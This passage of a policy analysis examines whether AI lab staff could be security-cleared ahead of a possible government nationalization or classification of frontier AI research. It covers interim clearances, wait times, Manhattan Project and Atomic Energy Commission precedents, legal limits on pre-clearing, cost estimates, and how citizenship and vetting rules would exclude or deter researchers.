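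The president and agency heads have other ways to give people access before they are cleared. Executive Order 12968, from 1995, lets agencies grant temporary access in exceptional circumstances while an investigation is under way, but only to the categories of information the person's work requires. The agency must also speed up the investigation. In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to someone with no clearance, if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. But officials must keep both the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum, so this power would suit a briefing for six engineers during a cyberattack much better than a year of research by 1,000.

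A president can also let staff start without the usual wait for clearance. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered immediate interim Top Secret clearances, with compartmented access, for up to six months for White House staff on a list from his counsel. There is no obvious barrier to a president trying the same for a list of lab employees if he badly wanted an AI project to continue. LawAI would prefer that agencies design expedited pathways before a crisis, with money for extra investigators and more use of interim clearances.

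Evidence on how often interim clearances go wrong is limited. In an undated document on polygraph screening, the NSA said it had given interim clearances to 554 applicants and dismissed five of them, or about 1%, because of their full background investigations. The agency had already rejected other applicants after the polygraph interview and first record checks, so these quick checks probably removed many of the unsuitable people. The dismissal rate also leaves out any spies whom both the quick checks and the full investigation missed.

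### A thousand people on one day

Suppose the government classified a lab's training research on December 7, 2026, and 1,000 employees, all US citizens, entered the queue for Top Secret clearances that day. Suppose also that the lab already had its facility clearance. The employees would add less than 1% to DCSA's backlog, so they probably wouldn't slow the system much by themselves.

If clearances took the average time for contractors, they would be granted around August 7, 2027. Slightly more than half the staff would probably be cleared by then, because a few very slow cases raise the average, though some people would wait over a year. In total, the staff would lose about 665 person-years of access to their work.

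Priority handling could make clearance much faster. Before 2005, investigators had a 45-day deadline for some cases involving people who worked in support of the president. According to *Yankee White background check documents*, a Defense Security Service employee told Trotter that the deadline was the only difference from a normal Top Secret investigation. The government's current target for the whole Top Secret clearance process is 75 days. It misses that target badly, but moving 1,000 people to the front of the queue is much easier than speeding up the whole queue. If the government met the target for them, they could start around February 20. Two to three months seems a fair guess, though no published test of priority handling covers a group this large.

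Suppose 700 of the 1,000 got interim clearances in 24 days, the average for the government's preliminary decisions. They would be back at work by New Year's Eve, while the other 300 waited for the full process. The 700 is invented, and the true figure could well be lower because many people at the labs have foreign relatives or past drug use.

| How the government handles the 1,000 | Average wait | Access lost in total |
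|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queue | 243 days | 665 person-years |
| Priority for everyone | 75 days | 205 person-years |
| Interims for 700, ordinary queue for 300 | 90 days | 246 person-years |
| Interims for 700, priority for 300 | 39 days | 108 person-years |

In the third row, the 300 people without interim clearances account for about four-fifths of the lost time. Early vetting would therefore save the most time for people with something in their background that takes months to resolve, and much less for an engineer with a clean record who has never lived abroad.

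The time that pre-clearing saves can be calculated from these waits, again using an illustrative 20% chance of a takeover or classification and assuming that half of those cleared early would still be the right people. With no warning, clearing someone in advance would save an expected 24 days compared with the ordinary queue, but only about four days compared with interim clearances and priority processing combined. With three months' warning, it would save about 15 days compared with the ordinary queue and roughly none compared with the combination.

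Premise 2 holds for the ordinary process but is doubtful if the government is prepared to hurry. Even then, the premise is strongest for work that needs compartmented intelligence, because interim clearances may not cover it and even people who are already cleared can face a further wait.

### AI in background checks

If AI also cuts full vetting to a few weeks, most of the remaining case for starting early goes away. DCSA said in June 2026 that AI was taking background checks "from months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). A DCSA official described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. This sounds like sorting and comparing records, which is a big part of an investigation but not the part where contractors wait longest.

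The contractor averages were published after that announcement, and the investigation alone still averaged 97 days for a Top Secret clearance. The hours evidently apply to particular tasks and not yet to a whole case.

Top Secret clearance times lengthened between fiscal 2022 and 2025, as the GAO noted, but they have since fallen. The government-wide average for the fastest 90% went from 220 days in the July–September quarter of 2025 to 148 days in the first quarter of 2026. The council projected a similar average for the next quarter, and it describes the current times as "much too high".

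Some adjudication is also automated. A system called eVetting decides the simpler cases without manual review, which the council says gets people to work weeks sooner. By June 2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies used it. The council had scheduled an August launch for a version that handles preliminary determinations, and said progress would be limited until it could expand that capability.

AI is improving so fast that it will probably soon collect and summarize records in almost no time. The waits for polygraph appointments and for interviews with former employers abroad will be harder to shorten, and officials may not want software to decide whether a researcher's foreign relatives are an acceptable risk. As of December 2026, the evidence suggests that provisional access would take weeks and a full Top Secret clearance would take months, with a good chance that the full clearance will take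 fewer months in 2027.

### How the Manhattan Project let scientists in

The US Army took over the atomic bomb program in 1942, when many scientists were already working on it. The Army soon needed tens of thousands more people, and it couldn't investigate them all thoroughly before they started.

According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the Army gave new employees a routine check. Security officers investigated further only if it suggested a risk or found too little information, which was typical for scientists who had recently arrived from abroad. Scientists were scarce, so project leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what he could contribute. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

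Once people had joined the project, Groves relied on watching them and limiting what they knew. Undercover agents worked in the laboratories and plants, and surveillance squads followed suspects. Employees could see only the information they needed for their jobs. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that dividing up information this way had delayed one route to the bomb by 18 months, although he disliked the policy and others on the project objected less strongly.

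J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most famous person to start work with an interim clearance. Groves chose him in February 1943 to run the Los Alamos laboratory, knowing that he had associated with communists. That June, Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, concluded that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party and suggested replacing him as one option. In July, Groves ordered his clearance "without delay", calling him "absolutely essential to the project". If full vetting had been required before he started, the laboratory would have had to open under someone else.

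The Army's investigations uncovered about 100 instances of espionage, and the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports more than 1,500 investigations of leaks. Most leaks came from carelessness, but Soviet agents obtained technical information from laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago before the Army and FBI found their sources. The worst spying happened at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945, and the project's security officers learned of it only after the war.

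Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, did the most damage there by giving the Soviet Union a substantial part of the design of the bomb. British officials had vetted him before he came to America in 1943, and the Americans relied on their word, so he is a poor example of the danger of admitting people first and checking later. The British had a German consular report from 1934 that called him a communist, but they discounted it because it came from Nazi officials. More time for vetting would have helped only if someone had taken that report seriously.

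David Greenglass, an Army machinist who also spied at Los Alamos, is better evidence for thorough checks. He had belonged to the Young Communist League, and a fuller investigation might well have revealed this. We can't tell from the wartime record how many spies a slower system would have caught, or how much it would have delayed the bomb.

### Reinvestigating people already at work

After the war, Congress imposed a sudden clearance requirement much like the one AI labs might face. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred people from secret nuclear data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the new Atomic Energy Commission had approved them (quoted in Wulf, 1976, *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*). The Commission was about to take over a project with more than 5,000 direct employees and 50,000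 contractor employees, as it told Congress (Atomic Energy Commission, 1947).

Congress let anyone who had access to the data under the Manhattan Project keep that access until the new investigations were finished, so the takeover didn't cause a mass lockout.

Without that exception, the project would have been in serious trouble. By July 22, 1947, nearly seven months after the takeover, the FBI had investigated about 6,500 applicants but had finished only about 1,500 reinvestigations of people with wartime clearances, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Second Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1947). Total employment was then 41,513. Not all of those people saw secret data, so the share of reinvestigations left unfinished is unknown, but the Commission was clearly running a bomb program with many people the FBI had not yet investigated.

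Some cases took much longer. Edward Condon, a physicist who had briefly worked at Los Alamos, needed reinvestigation because of his work as director of the National Bureau of Standards. Physics Today's *Condon cleared* (1948) reports that the Commission announced in July 1948, after two FBI investigations, that he could keep his clearance. That was 18 months after the Commission took over.

The Commission used emergency clearances for new staff. In 1949, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper attacked it for granting so many, as part of a broader charge of "incredible mismanagement". David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, replied that these were "calculated risks" needed to keep the program moving at full speed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949). A congressional committee investigated for months. Its ten Democrats cleared the Commission and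 praised its balance between "security by achievement" and "security by concealment", while six Republicans voted against the report, as Time reported. Because the vote split by party, the verdict is weak evidence that the risks were acceptable, but the dispute shows that officials who let staff start early may have to defend the decision in public.

The exception for existing staff is probably the most useful precedent for AI. A lab's researchers would already know most of the secrets in their own work on the day the government classified it. Locking them out would mainly protect whatever their colleagues discovered next. Congress could write the same exception into a law that classified AI research, which would let existing staff keep working without a wait, even if nobody had cleared them beforehand. The main danger is that a spy already working at the lab would keep his access too, possibly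 for a year or more, while investigators worked through the queue.

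## Can people be cleared with no classified work, how long would it last, and what would it cost?

A US company can't request clearances for its staff just because the government might take over or classify their work. One federal rule limits how many people agencies may clear, and a stricter one applies to companies. Both rules are much looser for people who already hold clearances. The president could remove most of the obstacle by signing an order.

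### The limits on early clearances

*Executive Order 12968* (1995), signed by President Clinton, bars agencies from requesting or approving more clearances than their work requires. They may normally clear someone only for a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". The limit makes sense because each cleared person could leak a secret or be recruited by a foreign spy, and each investigation takes time that investigators could spend on somebody else.

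The word "foreseeable" means that the work needn't have started yet. Given its draft rules on cryptography research, the NSA could plausibly argue that it foresees a need to clear a few dozen cryptographers at the labs. It would be much harder to demonstrate a need to clear 1,000 engineers in case Congress nationalizes their employer in 2028.

Companies that handle classified information must also follow the industrial security rule, 32 CFR 117.10. A company must determine that an employee's access is essential to a task related to a classified contract, and keep its requests to the minimum number. Requests "will not be used to establish a cache of cleared employees" (many people still call these "pools", the term in the Defense Department's older manual). The government normally pays for contractors' investigations, and cleared staff help a company win contracts, so without a limit contractors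 would have a strong incentive to request clearances for all their employees.

A company can request an investigation before a new employee starts, if the person has accepted a written offer and the job will begin within 45 days of the clearance. It can also get sponsorship while bidding for a contract, as *Contingent Offers on an Unawarded Contract* explains, since the bidding documents may be classified. Neither exception would cover a lab with no prospect of a classified contract.

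### Keeping people who are already cleared

The ban on caches applies to new requests. DCSA's *Management of the Defense Information System for Security (DISS)* allows contractors to keep an employee cleared with no classified work if they reasonably expect the employee to need access again. There is no deadline. The contractor makes this judgment itself, and DCSA asks only that it follow logically from the contractor's "mission objectives and operations".

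Suppose a lab gets 60 engineers cleared to adapt a model for an intelligence agency, and the contract ends after two years. If the lab expects more such work, it can keep all 60 cleared and later restore their access without a new investigation, provided nothing bad has turned up. It can also hire people who were cleared elsewhere and maintain their clearances on the same basis.

So a lab can already pre-clear people on a small scale, slowly and somewhat by accident. It is also normal for people to hold clearances they aren't using. The Performance Accountability Council tracks a large group in the Defense Department's records who are eligible for access but don't have it, although some of them have left. But a lab's classified contracts still determine who gets a clearance.

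### Who could change the rules

An agency has more freedom than a company. The industrial rule doesn't restrict an agency's power to give its own classified information to anyone it designates, according to the copy kept by NAVFAC, the Navy's engineering command. The NSA could therefore take on a lab's cryptographers as consultants and clear them itself, though under the 1995 order it would still have to show a foreseeable need for each of them. A company can ask for a waiver of the industrial rule. It has to explain in writing why it can't reasonably comply, offer alternative safeguards and propose an end date, and the agency that oversees its security must approve.

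The president could amend the 1995 order. A 1994 law leaves the president to set the procedures for access to classified information "by Executive order or regulation" (U.S. Code, *Procedures*, 1996). It requires a background investigation before access, except as the president permits. To clear lab staff in advance, the president could declare that preparing for a national AI project is a sufficient need, and tell the Defense Department to change the industrial rule to match.

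Congress could do the same by statute. This would take longer, but a later president couldn't undo it alone, and Congress could pay for extra investigators at the same time.

The legal obstacle is therefore serious for a lab acting alone but minor for a president who wants the program. This is a problem for anyone who recommends pre-clearing as something labs can do quietly, because clearing staff on a large scale would require the government to acknowledge, at least internally, that it expects to need them.

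### When a clearance lapses

A clearance can last a very long time if its holder stays in the same job. The government used to reinvestigate cleared people at fixed intervals, but it recently replaced those reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check people against criminal, terrorism and financial records. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) confirms that contractors' employees no longer face periodic reinvestigations, but they must fill in a new questionnaire every five years. Someone cleared in 2026 who stayed at the same lab could therefore still be cleared in 2031 without another full investigation.

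When cleared staff leave, their employer must remove their access and take them off its list of cleared staff. Continuous vetting normally stops once they no longer hold a position that requires it. Most people in the industry believe they then have 24 months to find another cleared job before they have to restart the clearance process.

This is only partly right. Jones notes in *The 24-Month Clock* (2026) that the current industrial rule contains no such number. It came from the older Defense Department manual, which the rule replaced in February 2021. The rule's tests are whether the person is still eligible and whether the investigation is still current. Jones says that once an investigation is seven years old, other agencies no longer have to accept it.

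But the 24-month limit still appears elsewhere. *Does Your Security Clearance Expire When You Leave the Military?* reports that a separate Defense Department manual still calls for a new investigation when someone rejoins a military department after a break of more than 24 months. The U.S. Army gives departing staff the same figure. DCSA's *CSR Tips and Tricks*, an older guide to the agency's record system, shows that the software wouldn't let a security officer send a request after a break longer than that. A researcher who left a lab should probably still plan on a two-year limit, even though the industrial rule omits it.

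The limit is likely to rise. According to ClearanceJobs' *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding*, people away for less than 36 months will need only a new questionnaire and fingerprints, if these raise no concerns. Those away for 36 months to five years will need selected checks rather than a full investigation. ClearanceJobs expected this to be possible by fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council had planned to have the necessary records system ready in September. There is some reason to doubt the date, because the Defense Department has been developing its new system for background investigations since 2016, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026).

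The difference between two years and three matters mostly for pre-cleared people who go somewhere with no classified work, such as a university or a startup. People who move between cleared labs can take their clearance with them. Jones says agencies are supposed to accept a current clearance within five business days, and the council reports that transfers inside the Defense Department take up to two. Transfers may be harder for people who have never used their clearance, because the Defense Department manual also counts a break in *access* of more than 24 months. A researcher cleared in 2026 who never saw a classified document could still hold her clearance at her own lab in 2029 but have trouble transferring it to another.

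Continuous vetting helps pre-clearing by keeping clearances current. But it can also raise an alert about a cleared person at any time, and an unresolved alert can delay her when she is needed. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts have delayed employees moving to new positions or programs. The council rates the government's progress on managing these risks as "poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

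### Would the right people be on the list?

People cleared now would probably still be cleared when AI development was nationalized or classified, at least if they stayed in a cleared job. Premise 3 also assumes that they would still be the right people, which is more doubtful.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures cover all staff, not just researchers, and predate Meta's expensive campaign that summer to hire researchers away from its rivals. At those rates, a lab that cleared 1,000 people today might still employ roughly 670 to 800 of them in two years.

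The most valuable researchers may be especially likely to leave, because investors will fund them to start companies. Eight researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 Google paper. All eight eventually left Google, though one, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024. If Google had listed its indispensable AI researchers in 2017 and the government had cleared them, most of the benefit would have gone to other companies.

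When a cleared researcher moves to a rival, her old lab loses her, but a government that plans to merge the leading labs does not, as long as her new employer has a facility clearance and keeps her clearance active. Even someone who has left the industry could return to a state project fairly easily within two years. The case for pre-clearing is therefore better for a single national project than for one company trying to protect its own work.

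New hires are a bigger problem than departures in a fast-growing company. If a lab has 1,000 technical staff, clears them all and then grows by 50% a year, it will have 2,250 after two years. If 640 of the original group are still there, they make up only 28% of the staff. To keep up, the lab would have to clear new people every month, and the rule against caches makes this hardest for those who have just arrived.

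AI may change the list even more. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used its model Claude for about 60% of their work. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Models have improved so much since then that both numbers are surely too low for late 2026.

If models do most of the coding and a growing share of the experiments, a state project might need far fewer people than a lab employs today. Pre-clearing them would cost less, but it would be harder to choose them in advance. Engineers who write fast training code look essential now, but in two years the project may mostly need people who can set research directions and check the models' work for errors. Models don't need clearances, though the government would have to approve the computers they run on for classified data, and that could easily take longer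 than clearing the staff.

LawAI argues that people working at the frontier usually have the most current expertise, because capabilities change so quickly. It sorts AI security experts into eight groups, from model evaluation to hardware, and the government can't know which of these it will need in an emergency. LawAI treats this as a reason for a flexible reserve of outsiders rather than permanent government staff. It is also a reason to review any list of cleared people at least once a year.

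Perhaps a third to two-thirds of the names on a list would still be useful after two years, and closer to a third if AI took over much of the work. A list of the few people with the broadest knowledge of a lab's systems would probably stay useful longer than a list of everyone with a particular job title.

### What it would cost

DCSA charges $6,240 to investigate and adjudicate a standard Top Secret case for the Defense Department, according to its fiscal 2027 price list (DCSA, 2025). A Secret case costs only $735 because it relies mainly on record checks. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* shows that the investigation part of the Top Secret fee has risen by a third since fiscal 2024, from $4,435 to $5,890. It is still only about 5% higher than in 2018.

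Many lab employees would cost more to vet because they have lived abroad or have family there. DCSA adds $990 when it has to check records or interview people overseas, and $74 for a screening when it finds a foreign connection. At the Secret level, a problem in the file can also lead to an interview that costs $1,056. After that, continuous vetting costs $94.80 a year per person.

Staff time probably costs as much as the fees. Each person has to fill in the long questionnaire and, for a Top Secret clearance, usually sit for an interview. They then have to complete annual training and report things like foreign travel. Those with regular access to the details of secret codes may also have to file financial reports that cover their spouse and dependent children. Suppose all this takes 20 hours over two years and an hour of a researcher's time is worth $300. For 1,000 people, that comes to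 $6 million, not counting the cost of losing anyone who resigns rather than go through the process.

Vetting AI staff would also delay other applicants. A thousand new cases would make DCSA's queue of 121,000 about 0.8% longer. If everyone in a queue of that size waited 0.8% longer than the 97 days that a contractor's Top Secret investigation now takes, the delay would be about 0.8 of a day each, or about 265 person-years in total. About four-fifths of people can start work before their final decision, so the lost work would be roughly 53 person-years, worth about $8 million at $150,000 a year.

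That estimate is very rough. Many cases in the queue are quicker than a Top Secret investigation, so the estimate may be too high. But Top Secret cases need much more work than most, so 1,000 of them would slow the queue more than 1,000 typical cases would. The government could avoid much of the delay by spreading the cases over a year or paying for more investigators.

Here is the whole bill for 1,000 people over two years, if half of them have foreign connections that need checking:

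| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investigation and adjudication | $6.2 million |
| Foreign checks for 500 people | $0.5 million |
| Continuous vetting | $0.2 million |
| Staff time | $6.0 million |
| Delay to other applicants | $8.0 million |
| Total | about $21 million |

The government would pay about $7 million of this in fees. No one would be billed for the rest, which is estimated from guesses about what people's time is worth.

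### When would it be worth it?

All the numbers in this example are illustrative, apart from the fees and the current waiting times. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government will suddenly require clearances for the whole group in two years' time, and that 64% of the list is still useful by then. (This would be true if 80% of the people stayed and 80% of those still did work that the project needed.) Pre-clearing then breaks even if

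cost = chance of need × share still useful × value of the time saved by a full list.

The time saved has to be worth at least $21 million ÷ (0.10 × 0.64), or about $328 million. If only the government's fees count, it has to be worth at least about $109 million.

Suppose next that a year of one person's access to their work is worth $1 million, which is in the region of what a well-paid researcher costs a lab. The value of the time saved by a full list of 1,000 then depends on how long they would have waited otherwise:

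| What would happen without pre-clearing | Average wait avoided | Value of the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queue, no warning | 243 days | $666 million |
| Ordinary queue, three months' warning | 153 days | $419 million |
| Priority for everyone, no warning | 75 days | $205 million |
| Interim clearances for 700 and priority for 300, no warning | 39 days | $107 million |
| The same, with three months' warning | 0 days | nothing |

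Pre-clearing passes the test easily if the government would otherwise put everyone in the ordinary queue, but it fails if the government would hurry.

Changing the other inputs matters less, except for the number of people AI makes unnecessary. Even if DCSA did the investigations for free, the time saved would have to be worth $219 million for the program to break even, so the program still wouldn't be worthwhile if the government would otherwise rush the clearances. If AI had made half of the remaining people unnecessary, the break-even value would double to $656 million, and the program would only just be worthwhile even compared with the ordinary queue.

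The exception is the chance of need. If that chance is one in three, the threshold falls to about $98 million, and pre-clearing narrowly passes even if the government would use interim clearances and priority handling. At 2%, the threshold is more than $1.6 billion, and pre-clearing fails in every row. A one-in-three chance is defensible for a clearance requirement that covers research leaders at the top labs before 2028, but too high for one that covers 1,000 staff at a single lab.

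But the result depends above all on the time saved, which is the only input that can plausibly be zero and the one that the government controls. DCSA's priority service for a Top Secret case costs $499 more than the standard one. Buying it for all 1,000 people would cost the government about half a million dollars, and only if the need arose. The price list gives no guaranteed speed, so officials would be wise to test the service on a large group before relying on it.

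The cost objection is much weaker for a short list. Suppose a major training project would stop without 30 of a lab's staff. Clearing them at the same cost per person would come to $630,000. With the same 10% chance of need and 64% still useful, having all 30 cleared would need to be worth about $10 million to justify the expense. A project that spends $10 million a day on computing would reach that by avoiding one day's standstill.

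Secret clearances are a cheaper option for a somewhat larger group. For 1,000 people, the basic fees would be $735,000, or up to about $2.9 million if every case needed foreign checks and an extra interview. A Secret clearance wouldn't let anyone read Top Secret work, but it would make a later interim Top Secret clearance cover more. For cryptographers, that could be worth a good deal more than the basic fee of $735 per person.

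## Whom would clearances exclude, and would talent leave?

A clearance requirement would exclude some researchers because they aren't US citizens, no matter how early their vetting began. Others might quit rather than let the government investigate them. The loss of non-citizens would be close to automatic and is probably the larger of the two. The number who quit would depend on individual choices, and most of the evidence on it comes from events that only partly resemble vetting.

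### Non-citizens

Executive Order 12968 reserves clearances for US citizens, with narrow exceptions. An applicant's history must show loyalty to the United States and freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". A citizen of another country almost by definition has another allegiance, and that country's government may be able to pressure their relatives. US investigators may also be unable to check what they did there. A particular Canadian or Chinese researcher may be entirely trustworthy, but the order gives officials little opportunity to determine that.

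A clearance rule would exclude permanent residents. In this respect it would be harsher than the export controls that shut out Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026, because export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons.

A non-citizen can get only a Limited Access Authorization. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, this is not a clearance. It lets the holder see classified information for one program or project, up to the Secret level, and ends when the project does. The current eCFR text of the industrial security rule allows it only in "rare circumstances". The person must have unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract, and there must be no readily available US citizen who is cleared or could be.

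The application process is demanding for the limited access it gives. Before applying, the company needs either an export license or a written decision that the government may disclose the information. The official responsible for the contract also has to endorse the application. The employee then goes through the investigation normally used for Top Secret, even though he can never see anything above Secret. The 1995 order also requires that investigators be able to check his past ten years. He can't get an interim clearance while he waits.

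Even then, a foreign researcher may see only what the US government would release to his own country. A British researcher might see a good deal, because the two governments share many secrets, while a Chinese researcher would see practically nothing.

The authorization also excludes some subjects completely, including nuclear weapons data, intelligence and communications security. So if the NSA's draft became a clearance rule, the authorization could be useless to the labs' foreign cryptographers, whatever their nationality.

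The 1995 order offers a way around much of this by letting an agency head, or the agency's senior security official, make exceptions to its limits on non-citizens when substantial national security interests call for it. A government determined to keep a particular French researcher could probably do so lawfully, but not quickly and not for hundreds of people at once.

### How many researchers are foreign nationals?

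People often answer this with figures about immigrants, which is a mistake, because many immigrants have become citizens and can hold clearances.

The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. As Just Security reports it, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were "foreign-born or foreign-educated" as of July 2023. That category would include someone born in Shanghai who became a US citizen in 2015, and it seems to include an Ohioan who took a master's degree in London, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers couldn't be cleared.

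MacroPolo, a think tank, used first degrees to track where AI researchers came from. Among the top researchers at US institutions who had papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, 38% had first degrees from China and 37% from the United States. Where someone took their first degree indicates fairly well where they grew up, but much less reliably what citizenship they hold ten years later.

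Figures for students come closer to measuring citizenship, because universities record who is on a visa. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET reported that about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities came from abroad, and that more than 80% of the foreign students who finished AI doctorates were still in the country five years later. Many of these people now work at the labs. It is hard to say how many have since become citizens, but qualifying usually takes five years of permanent residence, and people born in India or China often wait years for a green card first.

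The labs don't publish what share of their staff are foreign nationals. For technical staff at a frontier lab, 30% seems a reasonable guess, but I wouldn't be surprised by anywhere from 15% to 50%.

That guess matters a great deal for pre-clearing. Suppose the lab whose work the government classifies overnight has 1,000 staff, 300 of them foreign nationals. With interim clearances and priority handling, the 700 citizens would together lose about 75 person-years of access before they were all back at work. The foreign nationals would lose 300 person-years every year until they got exceptions or became citizens. Pre-clearing could prevent the citizens' loss but not the foreign nationals'.

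### Citizens with complicated backgrounds

Citizens face no automatic bar, but officials can still refuse them a clearance. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, in force since 2017, list 13 areas of concern, from allegiance to misuse of computers. Adjudicators are supposed to consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to recur. But one problem can be enough for a refusal, and any doubt counts against the applicant.

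Foreign relatives are probably the most common obstacle to clearance for staff at an AI lab. Having a mother in Beijing doesn't automatically disqualify an applicant. Adjudicators consider whether the relationship creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation, which depends on the country, what the relative does there and how close the two are. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favor. A naturalized citizen with an American husband, a house in Oakland and parents who are retired teachers in Chengdu has a reasonable case. Her case would be much weaker if her father worked for a Chinese defense institute.

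In one published decision, the Department of Defense (2018) refused an applicant access to classified information because of foreign influence. In another, the Department of Defense (2017) approved an applicant with ties to Afghanistan, but for access to sensitive rather than classified information. Applicants can answer the government's objections in writing or ask for a hearing, which is fairer than an unexplained refusal but takes time.

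Under the clearance guidelines, a second citizenship isn't disqualifying by itself, and neither is using the rights that come with it. Hiding the citizenship is a problem, as is entering or leaving the United States on the other passport.

Drug use is more awkward, because any illegal use can raise a concern and marijuana remains a controlled substance under federal law, even in states where shops can sell it. Applicants can often overcome the concern if they stopped several years ago, admit the past use and sign a statement promising to abstain. Clearance is very hard to get for anyone who says they intend to continue, and a federal statute bars agencies from clearing current illegal users. LawAI warns that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage people from Silicon Valley in particular, and suggests that agencies look back over fewer years or use more waivers. Congress may also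 loosen the rules. Angell (2026), in *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances*, reports that Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, and Zachary Nunn, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2026 to stop agencies refusing clearances over past marijuana use. The bill has not become law, and it wouldn't obviously help people who still use the drug.

When adjudicators review an applicant's finances, they look for unpaid debts, unfiled taxes and unexplained wealth. A 29-year-old with $20 million in company shares can easily explain where the wealth came from. A large stake in a Shenzhen startup would be a bigger obstacle, because the guidelines treat substantial foreign business interests as a possible source of pressure.

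Lying about any of this often hurts an applicant more than the truth would. Officials will normally deny clearance to someone who doesn't cooperate, for instance by declining a required interview. So a researcher who refuses on principle to answer questions can't expect to be cleared just because her record is clean.

### Residence and nationality in Britain

The United Kingdom, a close US ally, runs a clearance system without a general citizenship requirement. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so the British rules matter directly to a frontier lab.

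British Security Check (SC) clearance gives regular access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret. The UK government's *National security vetting* describes the checks and lists no bar on foreign nationals, and the government's *Vetting Explained* says that "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". Vetting officers do ask about nationality and overseas ties, especially ties to countries that have poor relations with Britain.

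In Britain, the usual obstacle to clearance is too short a period of residence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs. But according to AISI's *Careers*, Security Check (SC) clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting (DV), the level for regular access to Top Secret material, usually requires ten. The Welsh parliament, the Senedd, asks applicants whether they have lived in the UK for three years, but its *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) says a shorter stay isn't necessarily a bar so long as the checks can produce useful results, which suggests that residence matters mainly because it provides a record to check.

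Nationality becomes a barrier again at the highest level of British clearance, DV. AISI's *Research Scientist* advertisement, for a chemical and biological weapons specialist, says that DV is "largely restricted to UK nationals" and that the institute therefore couldn't follow its usual open policy for that job. A German researcher who has spent three years in London could quite possibly get SC and work on Secret material, while in San Francisco she could get at most a Limited Access Authorization. But if the British government classified frontier AI work as Top Secret, she would probably be excluded in London too.

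Britain is also slightly more open to clearing people ahead of need. It allows SC for someone an employer is considering for a job if they couldn't make "reasonable career progress" in it without clearance. The rule still requires an actual job, so it is much narrower than clearing a whole lab in case of nationalization.

### Who would refuse or quit?

Some citizens who could get a clearance would rather not apply. They may dislike the intrusion, fear for relatives abroad, want to keep publishing or object to military work. Surveys mostly cover objections to military work.

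In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of CSET published a survey of 160 AI professionals in US industry. About a quarter felt negative about working on projects funded by the Defense Department, and the rest felt positive or neutral. Attitudes depend heavily on the type of work. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in 2019, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Both surveys are old, and neither asked about security clearances. An objection to military work would also be a strange reason to refuse a clearance if the holder would only keep doing her current job.

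Fewer people quit over work than object to it. When Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, about 4,000 signed a letter and roughly a dozen resigned. But Google then decided not to renew the contract, so most of the signatories never had to choose between accepting it and quitting.

Researchers who leave a lab over vetting or its stance on China may simply join another American lab. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40% of his reason for leaving. The United States as a whole lost nothing by his move. If only one lab asked its staff to be vetted, it should expect to lose more people to other American labs than to China. If every leading lab did so, those who objected would have fewer places to go,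 and universities, startups and foreign labs would become more attractive.

### The China Initiative and what followed

The best evidence on people going abroad concerns scientists of Chinese origin after 2018. That year the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that came to investigate many academics, often for failing to disclose links to China. The department ended it in 2022 after several prosecutions collapsed.

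Between late 2021 and early 2022, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin in tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% of all respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

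They also traced scientists' actual moves using the addresses on their published papers. More than 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin switched from US to Chinese institutions in 2021, about a fifth more than in 2020. According to a Stanford summary of the research, departures to all countries rose 75% after the Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

The Initiative didn't cause all of that large increase. Moves to China had been rising for years before 2018 as Chinese universities got richer, and the pandemic disrupted migration partway through the period. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer the survey than contented ones. Scientists also feared prosecution, which is much more frightening than answering questions about their debts for a clearance.

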